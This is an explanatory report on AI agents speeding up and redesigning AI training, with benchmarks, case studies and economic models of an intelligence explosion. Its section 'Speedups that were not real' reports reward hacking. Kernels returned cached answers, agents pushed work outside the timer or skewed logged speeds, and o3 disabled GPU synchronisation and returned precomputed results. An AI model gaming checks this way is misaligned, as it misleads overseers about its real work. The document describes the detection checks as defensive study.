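Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup.

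As in real performance work, the model in this task has to rewrite code, run it, time it and try again, but it starts from much less efficient code. A 52-fold speedup with the same amount of arithmetic is possible only if the original program used less than 2 percent of the chip's peak speed, and developers of large models start from code that already runs far closer to the limit. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup.

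The comparison between models is more informative, because all of them started from the same code. It shows that Claude became much better at this kind of work within a year. The human figure is harder to interpret because it measures how long a person needs to reach a fourfold speedup, not how much faster a person could make the code with more time. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a repeat of the test.

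### Tuning a whole training run

InfraRSI, a system published in November 2026, is closer to what a developer of language models faces. It starts from a working setup for training a model on 8 or 16 GPUs, and an agent changes both the launch settings and the source code. The developers measured utilisation, which is

FLOP needed per update / (number of GPUs × peak speed × time per update).

The numerator leaves out any arithmetic that the program repeats to save memory, so utilisation rises only if training itself gets faster.

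| Model and GPUs | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 H100s | 25.3% | 43.8% | 1.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 8 H200s | 29.3% | 45.4% | 1.55 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, 8 H200s | 6.4% | 17.6% | 2.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 16 H100s | 8.7% | 13.2% | 1.51 |

The mean speedup was 1.83 times, or 1.59 without Gemma, and mean utilisation rose from 17.4 to 30.0 percent. Two other coding agents averaged speedups of 1.34 and 1.37 times on the same tasks, and a tuner that could change only the settings averaged 1.23.

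The two dense models ended up slightly above the 38 to 43 percent that Meta's engineers achieved with Llama 3.1, but Meta's run used thousands of GPUs, which lose more time to communication. So InfraRSI brought ordinary setups to roughly the level of expert human work, and the results don't show that it can improve much on a setup that experts have already tuned.

Gemma's large gain came from changes that failed individually. During training, a program can discard activations and recompute them later, which saves memory but adds computation. Switching this off made each GPU run out of memory by about 18 GB. Compiling the model, which merges many small operations into larger kernels, made it hang when a library of ready-made kernels was also on. A search that tried one change at a time would have dropped both. InfraRSI keeps a statistical model of how much memory each setting uses, and treats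 every out-of-memory failure as a lower limit on what that combination needs. After other crashes or hangs, it rules out only the combination of settings that conflicted. It estimated that turning off the kernel library would free about 14 GB. Switching off both recomputation and the library worked when combined with compilation and a new attention kernel.

The agent was bad at predicting which changes would help. The rank correlation between its predicted speedups and the measured ones was between −0.49 and −0.06, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For example, it predicted a 2 percent gain from compiling Gemma, but the measured gain was 55 percent. InfraRSI therefore tests some options that the agent rated poorly, and updates the ratings after each run.

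This works because each trial is short. In a test on the 9-billion-weight Qwen model, a search with 17 trials took about 7 GPU-hours and made training 1.74 times as fast. That speedup would save as much GPU time as the search used, not counting the agent's tokens, on a training run that would originally have taken about two hours on eight GPUs. An agent that can't predict results would be much less useful for questions that take a full training run to answer.

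### Speedups that were not real

When a program's reward is its measured speed, getting a false result from the timer or the correctness check is rewarded as much as a real improvement. This is a form of reward hacking, and kernels offer many opportunities for it.

KernelBench, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025, is the standard test of whether language models can write GPU kernels. It has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks, and measures how often a model writes a kernel that is correct and faster than PyTorch's own. The best models at the time did so on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks.

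In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Within days, users who ran the published code found that a kernel listed as 150 times as fast was about three times slower. The evaluation program had left the correct answer in memory before running the kernels, and some of them returned that stored answer instead of computing it. Sakana acknowledged the fault, withdrew the affected claims and revised its paper. Its researchers published a stricter benchmark that September.

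InfraRSI's developers found subtler cases in training code. Some agents changed how much data the program processed per update, or used lower precision than the task allowed. One version postponed part of each update to the following step, so the last postponed part fell outside the timed period. Another logged its steps at slightly different moments, which inflated the speed it reported.

They guarded against this with 16 automatic checks, applied to every run:

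- The run has to finish without errors and within the memory limit.
- The data, model, sequence length and number of updates have to match the original, and digital fingerprints show whether anyone has changed protected files such as the timer.
- The loss has to stay within a set distance of the original's.
- A clock outside the program has to agree with the speed that the program reports.
- A winning version has to beat the original again in fresh runs on the same GPUs.

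The checks rejected 400 of 1,212 stored runs. Most of these were ordinary failures such as crashes, and only 39 passed everything except the numerical checks. Those 39 were 3 percent of all runs, enough to mislead a search that always keeps the fastest result. The checks missed the postponed updates, which were found only by reviewing the source code.

InfraRSI by default allows the loss to shift by up to 3 percent, which could itself be a loophole. A rise of that size would matter, since halving the number of weights in a model raises the loss by about 5 percent in the fits of Kaplan and colleagues. But on the 9-billion-weight model, tightening the limit to 0.1 percent lowered the speedup only from 1.74 to 1.70, so almost none of the gain depended on the looser limit. The timed runs lasted only about 30 updates, however, so they can't show whether a change harms training after thousands.

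Even without cheating, a search can also overstate its results because timings are noisy. If timings vary by 1 percent and a search picks the fastest of 25,600 equally fast kernels, the winner will look about 4 percent faster than it is. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) gives a mild example. Its TriMul kernel took 1,111 microseconds during the search and 1,129 when the researchers timed it again under controlled conditions. InfraRSI measured noise of 0.04 percent on dedicated machines and over 6 percent on shared ones, so it sets a separate minimum improvement for each machine.

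Timing a GPU kernel can go wrong because the host computer doesn't wait for the kernel to finish unless the program tells it to, so a timer that stops too early measures only the launch. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described a kernel-writing test in which OpenAI's o3 switched off this waiting and returned an answer that the scoring program had already computed.

The roofline gives a minimum run time against which any reported speedup can be checked. Adding two 16-bit matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers means reading 268 MB and writing 134 MB, which takes an H100 at least 120 microseconds. If a test reports 60 microseconds, the kernel has skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong.

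### How much is left for a fixed computation

Utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, so if the arithmetic and its precision stay the same, these systems can speed up a model further by at most a factor of 1 divided by its current utilisation. After InfraRSI's changes, that factor is 2.3 for Qwen3.5-9B, 2.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, and 5.7 and 7.6 for the two mixtures of experts.

The real limits are lower, because some operations must wait for memory and GPUs must exchange data. If 60 percent were achievable, the dense models could speed up by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. Mixtures of experts have more room for improvement in theory, but they also spend more time sending tokens between GPUs, and nobody has shown how much of that time software could remove.

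For decode, where memory bandwidth sets the limit, Chen's single-user measurements leave a factor of 1.2 on the L4 and 3.7 on the H100.

Lower precision raises the maximum possible speedup, but a developer then has to test quality as well as speed. Quantisation aims to match the original model's accuracy, which limits how much a better recipe can gain. With 4-bit weights, QDA's models were on average only about 1 point less accurate than the 16-bit originals, so a better recipe in the same format could gain little more.

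## AI systems that design training algorithms

The speedups in the previous section are limited because they leave the computation unchanged. A training algorithm determines how much computation a model needs. It includes the loss that training minimises, the data or feedback the model learns from, and the update rule that turns a gradient into new weights. If a better update rule reaches the same loss in 10 percent fewer steps, it saves 10 percent of the arithmetic, however well tuned the kernels are. For the 70-billion-weight example model, that would save about 440,000 GPU-hours.

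Developers can reuse a training algorithm for every later model. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the Adam optimiser as an example of a method that was developed once and has saved computation ever since. Developers can also reuse a fast kernel such as FlashAttention, but it speeds up only one operation.

Many changes to a training program don't change the algorithm. Some only adjust a hyperparameter, which is a number supplied to the algorithm, such as the learning rate or the number of examples per update. A better value can save a lot of computation, but the best value often changes with the model, so developers may have to search for it again.

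### AI4AI-Bench

Chi and colleagues published AI4AI-Bench in August 2026 to test whether AI agents can improve training algorithms. It has ten research code repositories, each with a different kind of algorithm, such as reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation or one-shot pruning. The agent gets a repository, a starting model and a quick test it can run any number of times. It has four hours on one Blackwell B300 GPU to improve the code.

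The agent is judged only on its code, so it can't hand in a model it has already trained. The researchers run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours, then score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent can't access. They run the original code the same way, so extra computing time can't explain a difference in scores.

The ten tasks have different metrics, which Chi and colleagues convert to one scale. A model that has learned nothing about the task scores 0, the existing algorithm scores 0.1, and the optimum scores 1. For a result x that beats the existing algorithm's result b, the formula is

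score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(b)) / (φ(optimum) − φ(b)).

For most metrics φ(x) is x, but for perplexity it is −log x, which is minus the loss. In the pruning task, b is 53.4 and the optimum is 1. Reducing the perplexity to 13.0 lowers the loss from 3.98 to 2.56, which is 36 percent of the way to zero, so the score is 0.42.

The researchers tested six models at various levels of reasoning effort, 29 configurations in all. The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest, 0.117. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1, so it either made the code worse or produced no usable model.

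Most of the improvement came from two tasks, pruning and a puzzle game called Sokoban. They account for about 70 percent of the amount by which the mean exceeds 0.1, and the other eight tasks average only 0.12. In the Sokoban task, the original code trains a 3-billion-weight language model by reinforcement learning, and the model solves 17 percent of the boards. Six configurations raised this to 99.8 percent or more. The submissions with perfect scores generated boards, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This method works because an ordinary program can solve Sokoban, so it doesn't offer a better way to train models on problems nobody can solve in advance.

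### How often agents changed the algorithm

Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the changes in each submission into eight categories. Four cover how training is run: the run's length and how often it saves the model, the hyperparameters, which saved version to keep, and how many weights to train. The other four cover how the model learns: the loss, the feedback, the update rule and the data. Of the 263 submissions that the language model could classify, 141 changed only how training is run, and the other 122 changed at least one part of how the model learns.

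Submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, and the rest scored 0.126. Without Sokoban, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128. But stronger models changed the algorithm more often, so the gap may partly reflect their greater skill. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8 to 64 percent, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196.

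Agents can also improve an AI system without training anything, by editing its harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 could close about 60 percent of the gap to a perfect score on one set of office-document questions. The researchers had deliberately left the starting harness untuned, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

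### What a perfect score would mean

The optimum in AI4AI-Bench is the best value that the metric could take in principle, which may be impossible to reach. A perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every token of the Wikipedia test text with certainty, but text is partly unpredictable. In another task, a perfect score would require a model to give each of many different molecules a probability of 1. Chi and colleagues report that even the best system covered less than a fifth of the distance to the optimum, but this doesn't show how its work compares with a good researcher's, and they did not test human experts.

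The pruning task shows how much the choice of optimum matters. Agents had to remove 70 percent of OPT-6.7B's weights. The intact model had a perplexity of 10.86 in Frantar and Alistarh's tests, so an agent that pruned it without raising its perplexity would score only about 0.46. The original code, which uses OWL with Wanda's scores, leaves a perplexity of 53.4. The best submissions reached 13.0, removing nearly 90 percent of the loss that the original code's pruning added. Their loss is still 7.5 percent higher than the intact model's, a larger increase than Kaplan and colleagues' fits predict from halving the number of weights in a model.

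The original code only deletes weights, but the agents were also allowed to add training. One submission that reached a perplexity of about 13 changed how the code chose and adjusted the weights, trained the pruned layers by distillation, and then trained the whole pruned model on the intact model's outputs for 666 steps. NVIDIA's Minitron project had combined pruning and distillation in the same way in 2024. The large gain comes mostly from adding known steps that the original code lacked, though the agent still had to get a complicated procedure to work, and at one point it tracked down a bug that had driven the perplexity up to 572.

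The agents improved on-policy distillation much less, where the original method already includes training. The student model has 1.5 billion weights and is scored on its accuracy on 60 AIME competition problems, answering each one 32 times. The original code reached 43.6 percent, and the best submission reached 44.9. Only 5 of the 29 configurations beat the original. With 1,920 answers, the standard error of each score could be as high as 1.1 points, so the best of 29 results could easily be 1.3 points higher than the original's by chance.

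### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a short program that has an agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits one file and trains the model for five minutes on one GPU. It keeps the change if the loss on test text falls and undoes it otherwise. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Fortune (2026) reports that these changes made training 11 percent faster on a larger but still fairly small model. The time to reach the quality of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

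Karpathy had spent months tuning this code by hand, so the agent found real savings that an expert had missed. Most were small. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists new constants for the AdamW optimiser, an extra scaling factor in the attention step, and even changes of random seed. Karpathy said the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)". In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. Some of those changes altered the network's design, but people had already invented them for the competition.

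If most of the gain comes from tuning, an ordinary search over hyperparameters should do about as well. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the code and gave each method 24 hours of GPU time, three times over. One classical method, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps shifting and reshaping it towards the settings that worked. Another, TPE, looks for values that are more common among good trials than bad ones. The score is the loss in bits per byte of text, and lower is better:

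| Method | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 |
| Agent choosing the 14 values (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Chi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that autoresearch's edits behave like hyperparameter search and lose to classical methods. The claim that they lose is too strong for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored slightly better than CMA-ES and was level with TPE, given that repeated runs varied by about 0.002. Still, an agent that could rewrite the whole program did no better than a search over 14 numbers. The equal scores suggest that tuning accounts for most of the improvement available in five-minute runs, though the two methods may have found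 different improvements.

The agents had trouble keeping track of their own trials. Two methods that used a language model to choose settings ran out of GPU memory in 48 and 61 percent of trials, about as often as random search, even though the model had access to every earlier failure. The classical optimizer TPE ran out in 11 percent. The best combination used the optimizer CMA-ES to keep track of the search and had the language model propose settings in 30 percent of trials.

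A similar division of labour worked on tabular data. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), the best results on all four datasets came from having an agent write candidate components and a search choose among them. Classical search matched or beat autoresearch on three of the four. More elaborate agents may not help much. *FML-bench* (2026) found that autoresearch's simple rule of keeping any change that helps nearly matched a four-stage tree search, the most complex strategy tested.

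### Muon and the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, offers a direct comparison between people and AI systems. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 GPUs. The fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text holds the record. By spring 2026, 77 records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes.

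The best-known contribution is Muon, an update rule that Jordan and others developed in October 2024. It cut the record by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a weight matrix as a whole. Before this adjustment, the update would usually change the matrix a lot in a few directions and very little in the others. The sizes of these changes are the update's singular values. Muon makes them all roughly equal, so training also changes the matrix in directions where the gradient is weak.

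Computing singular values is slow on a GPU, so Muon uses an approximation that needs only matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, it scales the update X so that no singular value is above 1, then repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

Each repetition changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 grows to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, while a value of 1 stays at 1. Muon uses a longer formula that brings values close to 1 in fewer repetitions.

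Muon also worked on far larger models. Cunningham and Shetty list Kimi K2 (a trillion weights), GLM-4.5 (355 billion) and Arcee's Trinity (400 billion). Muon is now one of the standard optimisers in PyTorch.

AI systems contributed to four of the 77 records. Their contributions saved much less than Muon did, but Muon came early, when large gains were easier to find. For example, Hiverge's system saved about 1.2 percent by replacing slow loops with library calls, and Intology's Locus saved about 0.9 percent by merging two GPU operations. These savings were ordinary by the standard of other records. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 25 consecutive records from 2025 that cut the time from 181 seconds to 132, with a median saving of 1.1 percent. Each AI contribution had a human co-author, and how much the human contributed isn't public.

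Faster execution and better learning can both lower the speedrun time, though learning seems to matter more. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by a series of changes in 2025, which add up to 19 seconds from machine learning and 9 from engineering. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that the record time has fallen roughly in line with the FLOP needed, though AI models estimated the FLOP figures.

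In June 2026 a company called Recursive claimed that its automated research system had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. By late October the record stood at 39.9 seconds. Brunborg then claimed a time of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as the first record. His method gives the model hints from n-grams, short sequences of tokens that it can look up instead of learning. Large models probably learn such patterns early in training, so the method may save them much less.

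### Agents on the optimiser track

A separate track of the speedrun is closer to pure algorithm design, because the network and the data are fixed and contestants can change only the optimiser, the starting weights and a few related settings. The winner reaches the target loss in the fewest steps, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on this track. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours on roughly 10,000 runs, and people stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Claude's best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

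The agents were good at combining and tuning methods people had published. Claude's winning version included Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon it found in another contestant's public submission. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Some of their ideas may have needed more testing, because the agents often tried a new optimiser without first finding a suitable learning rate for it.

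Training for 60 fewer steps saves very little computing time on a model this small. The same 2 percent saving on the 70-billion-weight example would be about 88,000 GPU-hours, six times what the search used, but the experiment didn't test whether the saving carries over to a model of that size.

People soon regained the lead. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on this track, with eight GPUs per run. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after nearly nine days. By the company's figures, this closed 81.7 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, which implies a human record of about 2,600 steps. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6 percent and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1 percent, so newer models do much better at this kind of work.

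The leading laboratories run smaller tests of the same ability. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic has its models optimise a network's training on ordinary CPUs, and OpenAI gives an agent one H100 for less than a day to work on the main speedrun.

### AI-designed methods in large training runs

Automated search produced a widely used update rule before language-model agents existed. In 2023 researchers at Google introduced Lion, which a program had found by mutating and testing short pieces of optimiser code. Lion keeps one running average m of past gradients and changes each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by

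sign(β m + (1 − β) g),

where g is the current gradient and β is a constant such as 0.9. AdamW has to store two running averages per weight, so Lion would save 280 GB on the 70-billion-weight example if each average takes 32 bits. Google reported using it in production for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The researchers simplified the program's raw result by hand, so Lion was partly their own work.

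Agents built on language models have also begun to design update rules. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a new version of CMA-ES in which three neural networks, with 364 weights in total, adjust how the search distribution moves and changes shape. One variant matched or beat ordinary CMA-ES on six of eight control tasks and is available in a public software library. However, the new algorithm keeps most of CMA-ES's structure, and it trains small controllers rather than language models.

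AlphaEvolve contributed a faster kernel to Gemini, but this didn't change how Gemini learns. The contribution is still better documented than any AI-designed learning rule in a large language model. Companies rarely publish their full training recipes, so a learning rule designed by an AI system could be in use without outsiders knowing.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models up to GPT-6.2. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the losses improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved a lot since then. More computation, better data and better algorithms can all lower the loss, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from algorithms, or whether people or AI systems designed those algorithms.

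## Whether efficiency gains found by AI could compound

People who predict that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves often don't distinguish between three claims. The first is that an AI system could shrink itself until it runs on far less hardware. The second is that it could design a successor that takes less computation to train. The third is that the savings it finds could free hardware to run more AI systems as researchers, which would find more savings and free more hardware.

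Shrinking a model is mostly a one-off saving, because its size in bits limits how much information it can store. Savings from training new models that need less hardware could continue for longer, since each generation can use better training methods than the last. That alone would only continue the progress human researchers have made for over a decade. Savings compound only if each one helps AI systems find the next one faster.

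In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this feedback process can involve people and many AI systems, and need not be one program rewriting its own code. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the key question was the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much thinking power a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's "unquestionably", because in its models an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

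### A growth model for AI research

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computation, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A ∝ R^x × A^(−y).

The exponent x, the return to effort, is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With x = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 1.52 times as fast. The exponent y describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With y = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows the same group of researchers to 71 percent of their previous pace.

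Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so R rises in proportion to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(x − y).

With the values above, a doubling of efficiency changes the pace by a factor of 1.52 × 0.71, or about 1.07. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.7. Every doubling takes 93 percent as long as the one before, so without a limit on efficiency, infinitely many doublings would take about 60 months in total. There must be a limit, since no program can do useful work with zero computation. If y is 0.7 instead, the second doubling takes 4.3 months and progress keeps slowing down.

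| x | y | Second doubling | Time for a 1,000-fold gain | Next doubling after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.7 months | 30 months | 2 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 months | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.3 months | 56 months | 8 months |

Acceleration would be hard to recognise at first. The second doublings differ by about two weeks, far less than the error in any estimate of algorithmic progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Progress can be very fast without earlier gains speeding up later ones, for example because a company hires many people and buys many chips. This feedback can also begin long before anyone notices a change of pace.

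### The case for acceleration

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that x may well be larger than y. They imagine an AI system that can do every task in AI research, and ask what would happen if the number of chips then stayed the same. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a leading model of early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. The first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, but better software would soon reduce that time. They guess that so much extra labour could shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

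Progress then speeds up further if the ratio r = x/y is above 1. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, researchers can estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating that figure with particular caution. For image recognition, they cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

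They then adjust these figures. Better prompting, fine-tuning and similar methods might double r, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Keeping the number of chips fixed would lower it. Their final range, 0.5 to 2, includes values on both sides of the threshold. The adjustments are informed guesses, and any one of them could move r across it.

Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and duplicated work causes no loss. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. With r = 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 8 days.

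Davidson and Houlden extended the analysis in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimated a chance of about 60 percent that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. The chance of more than ten years of progress in under a year is about 20 percent, according to their summary of the paper. A "year of progress" here includes recent gains from both larger computers and better software.

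Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares several estimates of r, including one from chess programs by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and two by Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
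| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above 1. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on a single 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, so the evidence behind the estimates overlaps. They also mostly measure research effort by the number of people, although the computing power those people used was also growing quickly.

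### Experiments also need computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a lab with a million AI researchers and no extra chips might soon run out of ways to check their ideas. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort F with a standard formula:

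F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is the computing power for research, L is the labour of people and AI systems, and γ sets the weight of each. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose both start at 1 with equal weights, and labour then grows 100-fold while computing power stays the same. With σ = 2, research effort rises 30-fold. With σ = 1 it rises tenfold, and with σ = 0.5 it doesn't quite double, because even unlimited labour can't raise it above 2.

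If σ is below 1, efficiency gains keep adding AI researchers, but their research effort stops growing, so the return x falls towards zero. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 data points on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and computing power replace each other easily. But the models that labs wanted to improve were also growing, which made realistic experiments more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the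 size of the leading models that a lab could afford, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

The data can't show which version is right. Labs rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab used a third as much for research as for training, every year. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would still hold. If it changed, both could be wrong, and the second would be affected more, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of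 OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

Eth and Davidson reply that experiments also need less computing power as software improves. If better methods made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before starting them, and stop them as soon as the result was clear. Some work, such as improving prompts, already needs little computing power.

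These replies are weaker if experiments have to use models as strong as the best one. A lab that uses better methods to train a stronger model on the same chips then needs stronger models for its experiments too, so a full-sized experiment still takes the same share of its chips. Small experiments help if their results carry over to large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But under Whitfill and Wu's formula, a constant thousandfold saving doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

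### Gains that need larger training runs

A fixed number of chips could also limit what there is to find, since some past methods saved much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computation used in training. With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes a model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab has more computing power. If real progress worked like this, estimates of r from years of growing budgets would say little about what AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson raise the same problem themselves. Researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scale.

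But labs may have found methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. They had little reason to look for ways to get more out of a fixed amount of computation, and researchers with limited computing power would have trouble testing methods meant for large runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI systems on fixed hardware might find a different kind of improvement, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call such a shift in research "directed technical change". No one knows how large these other savings might be.

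Training time also limits how quickly gains can compound. If a new model takes months to train, its improvements can't contribute to research during those months. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, which is the boost to research productivity that one improvement passes on to the next system, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. In his model, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most this factor per development cycle, however fast the research goes. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect grows by at most 20 percent every six months.

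Eth and Davidson expect labs to shorten the training cycle. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a lab could cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. It could also rely more on prompts, tools and short fine-tuning runs. They think training time would delay an intelligence explosion but probably not prevent it.

Burtsev's model also accounts for labs learning from one another. Suppose each of two labs has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its competitor's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their reproduction number would be 1.1. In the model, an acceleration can end by itself when the remaining improvements become too hard to find.

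### The apple-picking model

The growth model uses one number, A, to describe how far research has come. It makes no difference whether people or AI systems made the last improvement, or whether the improvement was easy to find. Cunningham and Shetty think this leaves out something important about current agents. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while agents pick quickly but can reach only the lower part. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then

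apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H),

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose λ = 0.4, r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1. Spending one unit on agents leaves 75 percent of the apples, and spending two leaves 65 percent, but at least 60 percent will remain however much is spent on agents. Spending one unit on people instead leaves 90 percent, but people leave fewer apples than agents would once spending passes just over five units. The cheapest plan is to spend the first 1.8 units on agents and the rest on people.

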